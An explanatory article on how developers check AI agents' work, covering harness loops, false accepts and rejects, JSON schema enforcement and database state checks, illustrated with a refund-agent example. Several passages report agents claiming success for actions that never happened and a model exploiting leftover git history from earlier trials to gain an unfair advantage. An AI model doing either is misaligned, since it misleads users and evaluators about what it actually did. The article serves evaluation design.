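# How developers check whether an AI agent has done its task, and why good test results often fail in production

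## Agent runs, outcomes and the checks applied to them

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools, over many steps, to carry out a task. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can also edit files, update a database, send email or move money, so its mistakes can outlast the conversation. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, gather research and operate websites. To decide whether an agent did what the user asked, developers use checks, which are automatic or human procedures that accept or reject the agent's work. Checks can wrongly accept or reject work, so how far anyone can rely on accepted work depends on both the agent and the check.

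### What happens in a trial

A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. The harness is the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

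The model only generates text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as changing a file or a database. For this reason, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and the harness together. The harness can affect results considerably. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that check agents' work, and scored the programs on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the harness common to all the models and 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9 in the common harness but 26.2 in Codex. The harnesses also differed in their reasoning settings, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

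When a trial ends, a check can examine the agent's final message, the transcript or the outcome. The transcript records every message, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the files, database or other system at the end of the trial. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. If it doesn't, the agent has failed.

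This can happen because the message and the reservation come from different steps of the loop. If the booking tool returns an error, or the model never requests the booking, the model can still generate a final message confirming it. The harness ends the turn when that message arrives. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a false success and found many in the records of two agent benchmarks.

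Checking only the outcome can also miss broken rules. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and graded agents partly by comparing the final database with the one they expected. They point out that an agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. The database would still match, and only the transcript would show the violation.

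### The refund example

An invented example illustrates these distinctions here and in later sections. A shop uses a support agent to handle returns. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The order contains the $40 kettle and a $65 toaster, which the customer is keeping. Under the shop's policy, the agent must verify the customer's identity before doing anything else, then refund $40 only once, to the card that paid for the order.

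The agent has three tools, which verify identity, read an order, and refund a given amount to a given payment method. In a good trial, the model requests the identity check, and the harness returns a match. The model then requests the order record, which lists both items and the original card. It requests a $40 refund to that card, the payment system returns a confirmation, and the final message tells the customer to expect the money. The outcome is one new refund of $40.

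The agent can get this wrong in many ways. It might refund $105, the price of the whole order, or send the $40 to a gift card. If the first refund call times out because the payment system is slow, the agent might call the tool again, and the customer would receive $80. It might skip the identity check but do everything else correctly, which would leave the same refund record as a good trial. It might also refund nothing. In any of these trials, the agent could still close with "Your refund is on its way."

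### Where checks sit and who or what does the checking

People see agents at work in three settings. In a demonstration, a presenter chooses tasks and shows the agent carrying them out, often once each. In an evaluation, the agent attempts a fixed set of tasks with success criteria that the developer wrote in advance, usually on a test copy of the system and without real users. In production, real users use the agent on real systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation".

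A demonstration may involve no check beyond the audience's impression. Developers' earliest checks come before release, when they run the agent on the fixed tasks and grade each trial. They repeat this whenever they change the agent or its model. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and running several trials of each because a model's output varies between runs. For the refund agent, one task would be the kettle order, in a test database that the developer resets before every trial. Another might be a customer who fails the identity check and should get no refund. The developer knows the right result of each task beforehand, which makes grading much easier. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends automated tests of this sort particularly to organisations short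 of time, expertise or resources, but warns that they cannot meet every objective.

A check can also happen during a run, after the model requests a tool call but before the harness carries it out. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) built one for customer-service agents in *LedgerAgent*. Their software keeps a separate ledger of the records the agent has read. Before any call that would change an order, a refund or an account, it tests the call against rules written as code, for instance that the order belongs to the authenticated user and that a refund goes to a payment method in the records. It then allows the call, returns it to the model for revision along with the rule it broke, or blocks it. A call to refund $105 to the original card can be well formed but have the wrong amount. A test of its format alone would miss the error, but a rule that compares the amount with the price of the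 returned item would catch it.

A person can also do the check at this point. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, so that the run pauses before a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, until someone approves or rejects it. Whether the check is human or automated, it has to be based on only the transcript so far and the proposed call, because the action has not happened yet and there is no outcome to examine.

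After a production run, the developer can check the actual outcome, but any damage has already been done. The shop can compare its refunds with its orders, read a sample of transcripts and follow up complaints. Anthropic notes that such monitoring shows how real users behave and catches problems that artificial tasks miss. It also notes that problems reach users before the developer hears of them, and that live cases lack the known right answers that make an evaluation easy to grade.

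In any of these places, the checker may be code, a model or a person. Code tests conditions that can be stated exactly, such as "the order has one new refund, of $40". It is fast and cheap, and it works the same way every time. A model judge is a language model that grades the work, usually against a written rubric. It can judge, for example, whether the agent explained the refund clearly, but its verdicts may vary and need to be compared with human ones. A human reviewer who knows the field sets the standard for the other two but costs much more per case. Developers often combine these checkers. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks for a processed refund in the database and the required tool calls in the transcript, and a model grades the agent's empathy.

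### False accepts, false rejects and the base rate

A check can make two kinds of error. A false accept occurs when it passes incorrect work. For example, code that checks whether the order has a new refund, but not the amount, passes the trial in which the agent paid out $105. The check can also fail correct work, which is called a false reject. This might happen if the agent read the order twice and the check allowed only one reading.

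False rejects of the second kind occur in practice. Yin and colleagues describe a banking task in which the agent had to submit a card application and record why the customer was closing an account. A model wrote a check that allowed only the tools on a list, and the list omitted a harmless query that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the test set used that query, so the check rejected them all.

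The effect of a checking error depends on when the check runs. Before release, false rejects make a good agent look bad, and the developer may spend weeks repairing something that works. During a run, a false reject denies a customer a legitimate refund, while a false accept allows an improper one to be paid. After the run, a false reject wastes a reviewer's time, and a false accept leaves a failure unreviewed.

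Error rates vary widely between checks. Across the 19 models that Yin and colleagues compared in the common harness, the checks failed between 30% and 79% of valid work and passed between 4% and 21% of invalid work. Model judges are often more likely to pass invalid work than to fail valid work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors, cites a language model grader that passed 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and failed 16.2% of the right ones.

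The share of accepted work that is wrong depends on the base rate, meaning how often the agent is right before anyone checks, as well as these two rates. Suppose a check that passes 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work is applied to 1,000 trials from each of two agents.

| Per 1,000 trials | Agent right 70% of the time | Agent right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right work, accepted | 665 | 285 |
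| Right work, rejected | 35 | 15 |
| Wrong work, accepted | 60 | 140 |
| Wrong work, rejected | 240 | 560 |
| All accepted work | 725 | 425 |
| Wrong share of accepted work | 8% | 33% |

In general, if the agent is right with probability *p*, and the check passes right work at rate *t* and wrong work at rate *f*, then

wrong share of accepted work = (1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

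The check is identical in both columns. A larger share of the weaker agent's accepted work is wrong because the agent produces more wrong work and less right work. The two columns could also describe one agent on easy and hard tasks. If the refund agent handles single-item returns well and orders with several past refunds badly, an "accepted" result is much less likely to be right on the second kind of order than on the first. To bring the 33% down to 8%, the shop would need a check that passes fewer than 4% of wrong trials instead of 20%.

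The check still helps the weaker agent, and by one measure it helps that agent more than the stronger one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure a check's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of answers that are correct without the check. By that measure, the check adds about 22 percentage points for the stronger agent and 37 for the weaker one, though a third of the weaker agent's accepted answers are still wrong.

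Experiments on code show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks against much more thorough hidden tests. Programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. The base rate alone would push the results in this direction, since weaker models write fewer correct programs, but Stroebl and colleagues also suspect that weaker models write more fragile code that passes because of gaps in the standard tests.

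The table simplifies by holding the check's error rates fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions. The judges missed more errors when the solutions came from stronger models, and they recognised fewer correct solutions when the problems were hard. The study used written answers rather than agent trials, but similar shifts would change the figures above considerably. If the check passed 40% of the stronger agent's errors instead of 20%, the share of its accepted work that is wrong would rise from 8% to 15%. If the check passed only 70% of correct work on the hard tasks, the share of accepted work that is wrong there would rise from 33% to 40%. To know how far to trust accepted work, a developer therefore has to measure the check's error rates on that agent's work, using the kind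 of task the agent will face.

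## Checking the form of an output with schemas

A harness has to read a tool call before running it, so code usually checks the form of the call first. Models generally write tool calls in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema. Checking an output against a schema needs no access to the shop's records, but it misses most of the mistakes that the refund agent could make.

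### Validating a refund call

The shop could describe its refund tool with the schema below. Besides the amount and payment method, the tool takes an order number and an item, so the shop can tell what each refund was for.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "item_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01 },
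    "payment_method": { "enum": ["original_card", "gift_card"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "item_id", "amount", "payment_method"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A correct call for the broken kettle would look like this:

```json
{ "order_id": "A-5571", "item_id": "kettle",
  "amount": 40, "payment_method": "original_card" }
```

The harness first parses the text, which fails if a bracket is missing or if the model wrote a sentence before the object. A validator then confirms that the call has all four required fields and no others. Next, it checks the types. An amount of `"40"` fails because the quotation marks make it a string rather than a number. Finally, it checks that the values are permitted, and rejects an amount of −40, the order number `5571` without its prefix, or the payment method `store_credit`.

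If the call fails validation, the harness can refuse to run it. It can also repair the call, for example by removing the stray sentence or turning `"40"` into 40. Repair is safe only when the text has one plausible reading. Code that deletes commas would turn `"40,00"`, a common European way of writing forty, into 4,000. The harness can also send the validator's error message back to the model, which then generates a new call. Each retry takes time and tokens and can fail again, so developers usually limit the number of attempts.

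A badly written schema also causes false rejects. If the shop moves to five-digit order numbers, this schema will reject every new order until someone updates the pattern.

### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

The simplest way to get JSON from a model is to ask for it in the prompt, perhaps with the schema and some examples. How well this works depends on the model and the schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) prompted a very small Llama model, with one billion parameters, to write JSON for thousands of real schemas. Its output was valid for 90% of a set of simple function calls, but only 13% of the schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

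JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, makes the output parse as JSON but does not make it match a particular schema, so a refund call could still omit the amount. The developer also has to ask for JSON in the prompt. Otherwise, according to OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit.

With schema-enforced output, the developer sends the schema with the request, and the provider's software prevents the model from departing from it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that training alone was not enough. On the company's own test of complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%, a newer model trained to follow schemas scored 93%, and enforcement raised the newer model's score to 100%. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 (*Structured outputs on the Claude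 Developer Platform*, 2025) and made the feature generally available in February 2026.

Developers can enforce a schema on the model's final answer or on its tool calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Enforcement makes the model send `2`, where it might otherwise send `"two"` or `"2"` and break the tool.

### How constrained decoding works

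Providers enforce schemas through constrained decoding. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model samples one. Constrained decoding adds a step before sampling that blocks any token that would break the schema.

OpenAI's 2024 announcement explains the procedure. The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which strings are valid. After each token, it uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens may come next. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which engineers call masking, and draws from the rest. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability is

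*p*(*t*) ÷ (sum of *p* over all tokens in *A*) if *t* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

The set *A* changes constantly. For instance, an opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through a field's name.

Suppose a customer has asked the refund agent for store credit, which the schema does not permit. When the model reaches the payment method, it might give a 60% probability to a token that begins `store_credit`, 25% to one that begins `original_card`, 10% to one that begins `gift_card`, and 5% to everything else. Masking leaves only the two permitted options, and their probabilities rise to 71% and 29%. The harness then receives a valid call that sends the money somewhere the customer did not ask for. Without the mask, the call would probably have failed validation, and the harness could have sent it back. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input doesn't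 fit the schema, and suggests telling it what to return in such cases. The shop could add `other` to the permitted payment methods and pass those cases to a person.

Some software compiles the schema into a finite state machine instead of a grammar. A state machine has a fixed list of states, each with a list of permitted next tokens. This is enough for the refund schema, but not in general for recursive schemas, in which an object may contain objects of the same kind to any depth. Unlike a grammar, a state machine cannot keep track of any number of open brackets.

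Compiling a schema takes time, mostly on the first request that uses it. According to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*, it can take a few minutes on Amazon Bedrock, which then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours. Masking adds fairly little time on recent software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that enforcing a JSON format slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 in two eight-billion-parameter models.

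### Gaps in enforcement

JSON Schema has many features, and no provider's software enforces all of them. Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 schemas from public code, web services and function calls to find out how much of the language six systems could handle. They distinguished three measures of coverage:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the software accepts without an error or a crash.
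- Empirical coverage is the share for which the output in the experiment complied with the schema.
- True coverage is the share for which the software's constraints match the schema exactly, so that it permits every valid output and blocks every invalid one.

Declared coverage can be much higher than empirical coverage, as these results from early 2025 show. Guidance, Llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar are open-source tools.

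| Software | Simple function calls: declared | Simple function calls: empirical | Schemas with 100–500 fields: declared | Schemas with 100–500 fields: empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the long schemas but complied with every one it accepted. Outlines accepted almost half of them but rarely produced a compliant output, largely because it timed out. The open-source tools all ran the same small Llama model while OpenAI used its own, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others. Guidance did best on the benchmark, which the Guidance project hosts. All the tools have changed since, so the figures are better evidence of the gap between accepting a schema and enforcing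 it than of how the tools rank now.

Nobody can measure true coverage by trial, because most schemas permit an unlimited number of outputs. Empirical coverage may overstate it, since a model can happen to write valid output even where the software enforces nothing. To estimate true coverage better, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with examples of valid and invalid data in 45 categories. XGrammar accepted at least one invalid example in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. But XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only three categories, compared with 25 for Guidance. Some tools also blocked valid examples, an error that is hard to notice in use because the model writes something else that the software allows.

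According to their current documentation, the large providers would treat the refund schema differently. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum` as unsupported, along with recursive schemas and limits on string length. If a developer sends the schema unchanged, the service returns an error. Most of Anthropic's software libraries avoid this by removing the minimum and adding it to the field's description as a hint for the model. The libraries that validate responses then check the result against the original schema. OpenAI enforces both `minimum` and `pattern`, except on fine-tuned models. Google's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum` as supported but does not list `pattern` among the properties for strings, and it says the model ignores unsupported properties. Gemini would therefore accept the refund schema without an error but would not enforce the form of the order number.

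Even with a supported schema, the output may not match it. A model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal need not follow the schema. Anthropic's service still returns the HTTP status code for success in this case, so a harness that checks only that code will miss the refusal. Output can also end early at the token limit, leaving the object incomplete. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders on a related failure, in which a confused model keeps printing valid text without closing the object until it reaches the limit. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of permitted values, so `Gift card` might come back as `Gift Card`. A harness should therefore check why the model stopped and validate the output again in its own code.

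Anthropic allows at most 20 tools with enforced schemas in one request. It advises developers with many tools to reserve enforcement for those where a violation would cause real problems. The shop would therefore prioritize its refund tool over the tool that reads an order.

### Valid calls with wrong values

The customer with the broken kettle is keeping the toaster. Suppose the agent sends this call anyway:

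```json
{ "order_id": "A-5571", "item_id": "toaster",
  "amount": 65, "payment_method": "original_card" }
```

Every field is present, every type is right and every value is allowed, so the call passes. Because the validator checks one call at a time, it would also pass a second $40 refund after a timeout, or a refund issued without the identity check.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fill a valid form with wrong values in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared the answers with ones people had prepared and a model had cross-checked. The sources were 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on scanned or complex documents and 115 based on recorded meetings. All the models received the documents and meetings as text, so the results don't depend on how well a model handles images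 or sound. Most models followed the schema in 94% to 99% of cases. The main score was the share of fields with exactly the right value, and the best scores were 83.0% on Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on documents and 23.7% on meetings.

The scoring is strict. A model that writes "United States" where the answer is "American" gets no credit for that field, and the right items in the wrong order count as wrong. Giving credit for overlapping words raised the score of the top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, from 79.8% to 86.9% across all sources, so strictness explains only part of the shortfall. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where the provider allowed it, saying that companies usually run extraction that way. Models that reason first might do better, particularly on long transcripts. Even so, GPT-5.4's output met the schema 99.3% of the time but had every field right in only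 46.9% of cases.

Enforcing a schema can fix some wrong values, but only those that are wrong because of their format. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, with and without constrained decoding. Without enforcement, four models produced valid output on 78.6% to 92.9% of the tasks, and the fifth on all of them. With it, all five produced valid output on every task. On one task, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, sometimes with a dollar sign. Enforcement made them write the prices as numbers, and the numbers were correct.

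Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model made only the search, and enforcing the schema didn't change this because the schema required only at least one call. A schema that required two calls would have blocked this output, but some services can't enforce that. Anthropic's, for example, can only enforce a minimum list length of zero or one. Requiring a second call also would not guarantee that the call was good. A different model made both calls under enforcement, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

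With 14 tasks, a single failure moves a model's score by seven points, so Chavan's examples are more informative than the percentages. Verma's larger test of tool calls had a similar result. It used version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time without schema enforcement, but just over half of those calls were correct. Enforcing the schema changed neither figure. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suggests that this gain came from calls that had the right content but were malformed without enforcement.

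The same test included requests that none of the available functions suited, so the model should have made no call. Mistral-7B made one anyway in 54% of these cases, compared with 8.5% for Qwen3-8B. A schema for the refund tool cannot catch this error, since an unnecessary refund has the same form as a necessary one. Verma also had to exclude a fourth model because it wrote its calls in a format the scoring program could not read. The program had marked most of the model's calls as invalid and counted the unreadable ones as correct decisions not to act.

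### Whether enforcement makes answers worse

Masking can change the answer as well as the format because it changes which token comes next. In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that requiring formats such as JSON weakened models' reasoning. Will Kurt, writing for the company behind Outlines, replied that the decline came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts. With every tool they tried, accuracy was the same or slightly higher with the format enforced than without.

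Measurements from 2026 reopened the question. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) defines the tax as the accuracy a model loses when the software enforces a schema, compared with its accuracy on the same problems without enforcement. The table compares Ray's main results with those of Geng and colleagues and Verma. In all of these results, the model without enforcement was still asked for JSON or a similar structure.

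| Study | Model | Task | Correct without enforcement | Correct with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | School mathematics | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Ray | Three models below 2 billion parameters | Short puzzles | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Ray | Qwen2.5-3B | Short puzzles | 39.0% | 23.7% |
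| Ray | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Calendar calls | 91.5% | 48.0% |

The disagreement is partly about whether the schema leaves room for reasoning. The schema that Geng and colleagues used had a field for reasoning before the field for the answer, whereas Ray's puzzle schema had a field only for the answer. In a smaller experiment with four models, Ray found that 26.8% of answers were correct with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a field for a short rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem freely and the software put the answer into the schema afterwards. Ray recommends the last approach.

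The comparison also depends on what happens to malformed answers. Without enforcement, many of the right answers to Ray's puzzles came in JSON that the harness could not use. If the harness discards them, the score without enforcement falls from 19.7% to 12.0%, hardly better than the 11.0% with enforcement. Enforcement clearly made errors harder to see, as the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, answered more accurately under enforcement because it had been poor at writing JSON unaided.

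Neither point explains the calendar result. There the model wrote the same kind of JSON object in both conditions, with no reasoning first, and all 200 outputs in each were valid. Of the 104 wrong calls under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a valid call for 180 minutes. A schema check passes every call in both conditions, so the wrong share of accepted work in the earlier formula stays at 8.5% without enforcement and 52% with it.

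Geng and colleagues describe one way masking could cause such errors. When a model is about to write 89,000, masking may block the comma, because JSON numbers cannot contain one, and the model may then continue with an unlikely sequence of digits such as 890000. Their example is hypothetical, and Ray did not establish that anything similar happened with the calendar.

The two results for Llama-3.1-8B are also hard to reconcile, since both came from the same set of mathematics problems. The experiments used different prompts and software, and either could have affected the results. Verma warns that such comparisons easily go wrong. In a first run, Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode had been left on, and most answers hit the token limit before they were complete. The model therefore scored only 27.2% when writing freely, which looked like an effect of the format.

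None of these experiments tested the large commercial models that many agents use, so they don't show whether enforcement reduces those models' accuracy, or by how much. Many of those models reason before they write their output. Anthropic advises keeping the reasoning in that separate stage and warns that a schema field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal. A field for a short explanation is acceptable, but Anthropic's service writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation would come after the amount it was meant to help the model work out. For any model, the developer can measure the effect of enforcement by running the same tasks with and without it and counting correct calls rather than valid ones.

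### Checks beyond the schema

Google tells developers to validate values in their own code even when the service guarantees the output's form. For a tool call, this code runs after schema validation and before the harness makes the call. Only a check of the outcome can show whether the call had its intended effect.

Some rules concern how fields relate to one another. Anthropic's documentation includes an invoice with two widgets at $150 each, a setup fee of $200 and a total of $500. A schema can require each of these values to be a number, but JSON Schema cannot add them up. A line of code can multiply quantities by prices and compare the sum with the total. If the model copies the price of a widget as $130, the sum is $460 and the code rejects the record. The check misses errors that are consistent with one another, for example if the model also writes $460 as the total.

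Checking other rules requires the shop's records. The order number `A-5517` fits the pattern as well as `A-5571` does, and only a database query can show that order `A-5517` doesn't exist. The same records are needed to check the rules from the previous section that the order must belong to the customer and the amount must match the price of the item.

When the value comes from a document, code can search the document for it. Singh and colleagues describe a model that listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". The longer phrase passes any schema that requires text, but a search of the source would not find it. Exact comparison also rejects correct values that a model has written differently. Chavan's first scoring counted "TechCorp Inc." and "TechCorp Inc" as different companies. When Chavan ignored capitals, spaces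 and punctuation, 10 apparent errors disappeared and 13 real ones remained. Dates need more work, since code must convert a phrase like "next Tuesday" into a calendar date before comparing it.

The toaster call passes nearly all of these checks. The order exists and belongs to the customer, the toaster is in it, and $65 is its price. The error shows only in the customer's message, which mentions a broken kettle. Code cannot reliably interpret a free-text complaint, so the shop would need a model or a person to compare the message with the call. Alternatively, the agent could ask the customer to confirm the item and the amount. If customers chose the item on a return form, code could compare their choice with `item_id` and catch the mistake before any money moved.

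## Checking the final state of the system the agent changed

The agent's $65 refund for the toaster passes nearly every check on the call itself, but an evaluation can easily catch the mistake. The developer wrote the task and knows that the customer returned a kettle, so they can look in the test database afterwards to see which item the shop refunded. This is a state check, which inspects the outcome directly instead of relying on the agent's final message.

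### Building a state check

The developer resets the test system to a saved copy before each trial, so that they all begin with the same records. After the agent attempts the task, code queries the relevant records or compares the whole database with the one a correct trial would leave.

Skipping the reset can make a check pass an agent that failed or fail one that succeeded. If a $40 refund from the last trial is still in the database, a check that looks for such a refund will pass an agent that did nothing, and a check that expects exactly one will fail an agent that correctly issued it. Leftover data can also help the agent do the task. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a log of changes to code, from earlier trials.

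For the kettle order, the check could look like this:

```python
before = snapshot(db)
run_agent(task)
after = snapshot(db)

new_refunds = added_rows(before, after, "refunds")
assert len(new_refunds) == 1

r = new_refunds[0]
assert r.order_id == "A-5571"
assert r.item_id == "kettle"
assert r.amount == 40
assert r.payment_method == "original_card"
assert r.status == "processed"

assert all_changes(before, after) == [("refunds", "added", r.id)]
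```

Each assertion is a condition that must be true for the trial to pass. The count catches an agent that refunded nothing or paid twice after a timeout. The next five lines catch the toaster refund, the $105 refund, the gift card and a refund that the payment system never completed. The last line checks that the new refund is the only row the trial added, edited or deleted. It would catch an agent that issued the right refund but also changed the customer's address.

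In most real systems, a correct trial changes other rows too, such as an activity log or the time of the customer's last contact. The developer has to exempt these rows from the check, or it will reject every trial. But the check will then miss any damage the agent does to them.

The developer can test the assertions by running them on a reference solution, a series of tool calls known to be correct. Anthropic recommends this because it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work. A reference solution can also replace most of the assertions. The developer runs it on one copy of the database and the agent on another, then compares the two copies.

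Sometimes the right outcome is no change at all. *tau3 bench*, part of the documentation for the evaluation tool EvalScope, includes a sample task in which a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the agent should refuse to cancel. The list of expected actions is empty. The score depends on the database and on any information the agent must give the customer, and this task requires none. The task also includes a written statement that the agent should refuse, but it doesn't count towards the score. An agent would therefore pass if it crashed at the start, or if it did nothing but tell the customer that the reservation was cancelled.

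### How τ²-bench grades the database

The airline task comes from a later version of τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the original, Yao and colleagues annotated each task with the calls that should change the database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she asks to know both savings. In the correct trial, the agent makes one change to the database, returning the bottle with the refund going to a particular credit card. The final database must match the one this call produces, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up records in any order and any number of times.

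This comparison is fair only if the task has a single right result. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each customer's instructions so that they settled every choice that could affect the database, such as the payment method. To find choices they had missed, they ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks where the agent rarely succeeded.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps this method for the shop and the airline and adds a telephone company, where the customer also has tools. The agent might ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the simulated customer then changes the setting on a simulated phone. The benchmark grades the telephone tasks by checking assertions about the final state, such as that the phone has service, instead of comparing whole databases.

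Barres and colleagues assembled these tasks from small parts. Each part has a function that creates a problem, one that solves it and one that tests whether it is solved. For every combination, software confirmed that the tests passed after the last solution step and not before. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

A τ²-bench task can also require that certain calls appear in the transcript, that the agent's messages contain certain facts, or that the conversation fits a written description. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on designing such benchmarks, in most tasks the main score leaves out the checks on calls and messages. A published score therefore mostly reflects the final state of the database.

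### Checks that are too strict or too loose

A check that compares whole databases rejects any good result that the task's author did not foresee. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get what Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer, but the evaluation marked the attempt as a failure. Whether this was a false reject depends partly on the airline, which might prefer to close the loophole. A state check cannot determine this, so the developer has to decide whether to change the policy or the expected result.

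Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) describe a clearer case in *Beyond Task Completion*. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a ticket, but the airline's policy allowed neither. GPT-5 refused both requests, then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy did allow. Making the booking would have changed the database, and GPT-5 would have failed the trial. It passed only because the customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could book anything.

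The task also had written assertions, which required only that the agent not cancel or change the old reservation. The new booking satisfies them, but so would three new bookings that the customer never asked for. Similarly, in the telephone tasks, an assertion that the phone has service would pass an agent that restored service but also moved the customer to a more expensive plan, unless another assertion covered the plan. In general, comparing more of the database catches more side effects but also rejects more valid alternatives.

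One response is to combine strict code with more flexible judgment. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, built 796 tasks on simulated versions of 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to reply to her husband's email and arrange a different time for dinner. A standing instruction tells the agent to text him afterwards. Up to four checks grade each attempt:

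| Check | What it examines in the dinner task | Agreement with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion code | Whether the agent sent exactly one reply in the husband's email thread | Not measured in this way |
| Database-difference judge | Whether the agent's changes achieve the same thing as the reference solution's, and whether it changed anything unrelated | 97.5% |
| Final-response judge | Whether the agent's report to the user matches a reference report | 92% |
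| Instruction judge | Whether the agent also sent the text message | 100% |

The three judges are language models, and each verdict is the majority of three separate judgments. The database-difference judge is given both sets of changes, so it can accept an email worded differently from the reference, which an exact comparison would reject. Only the instruction judge reads the transcript.

The agreement figures come from an audit of 200 transcripts. Reviewers saw the judge's verdict and explanation along with the evidence, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge. The figures also don't separate false accepts from false rejects. Yang and colleagues looked at attempts where the assertion code disagreed with the database-difference judge. A model's review of a sample suggested that the code had wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts, and the researchers then corrected the assertions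 that were too strict.

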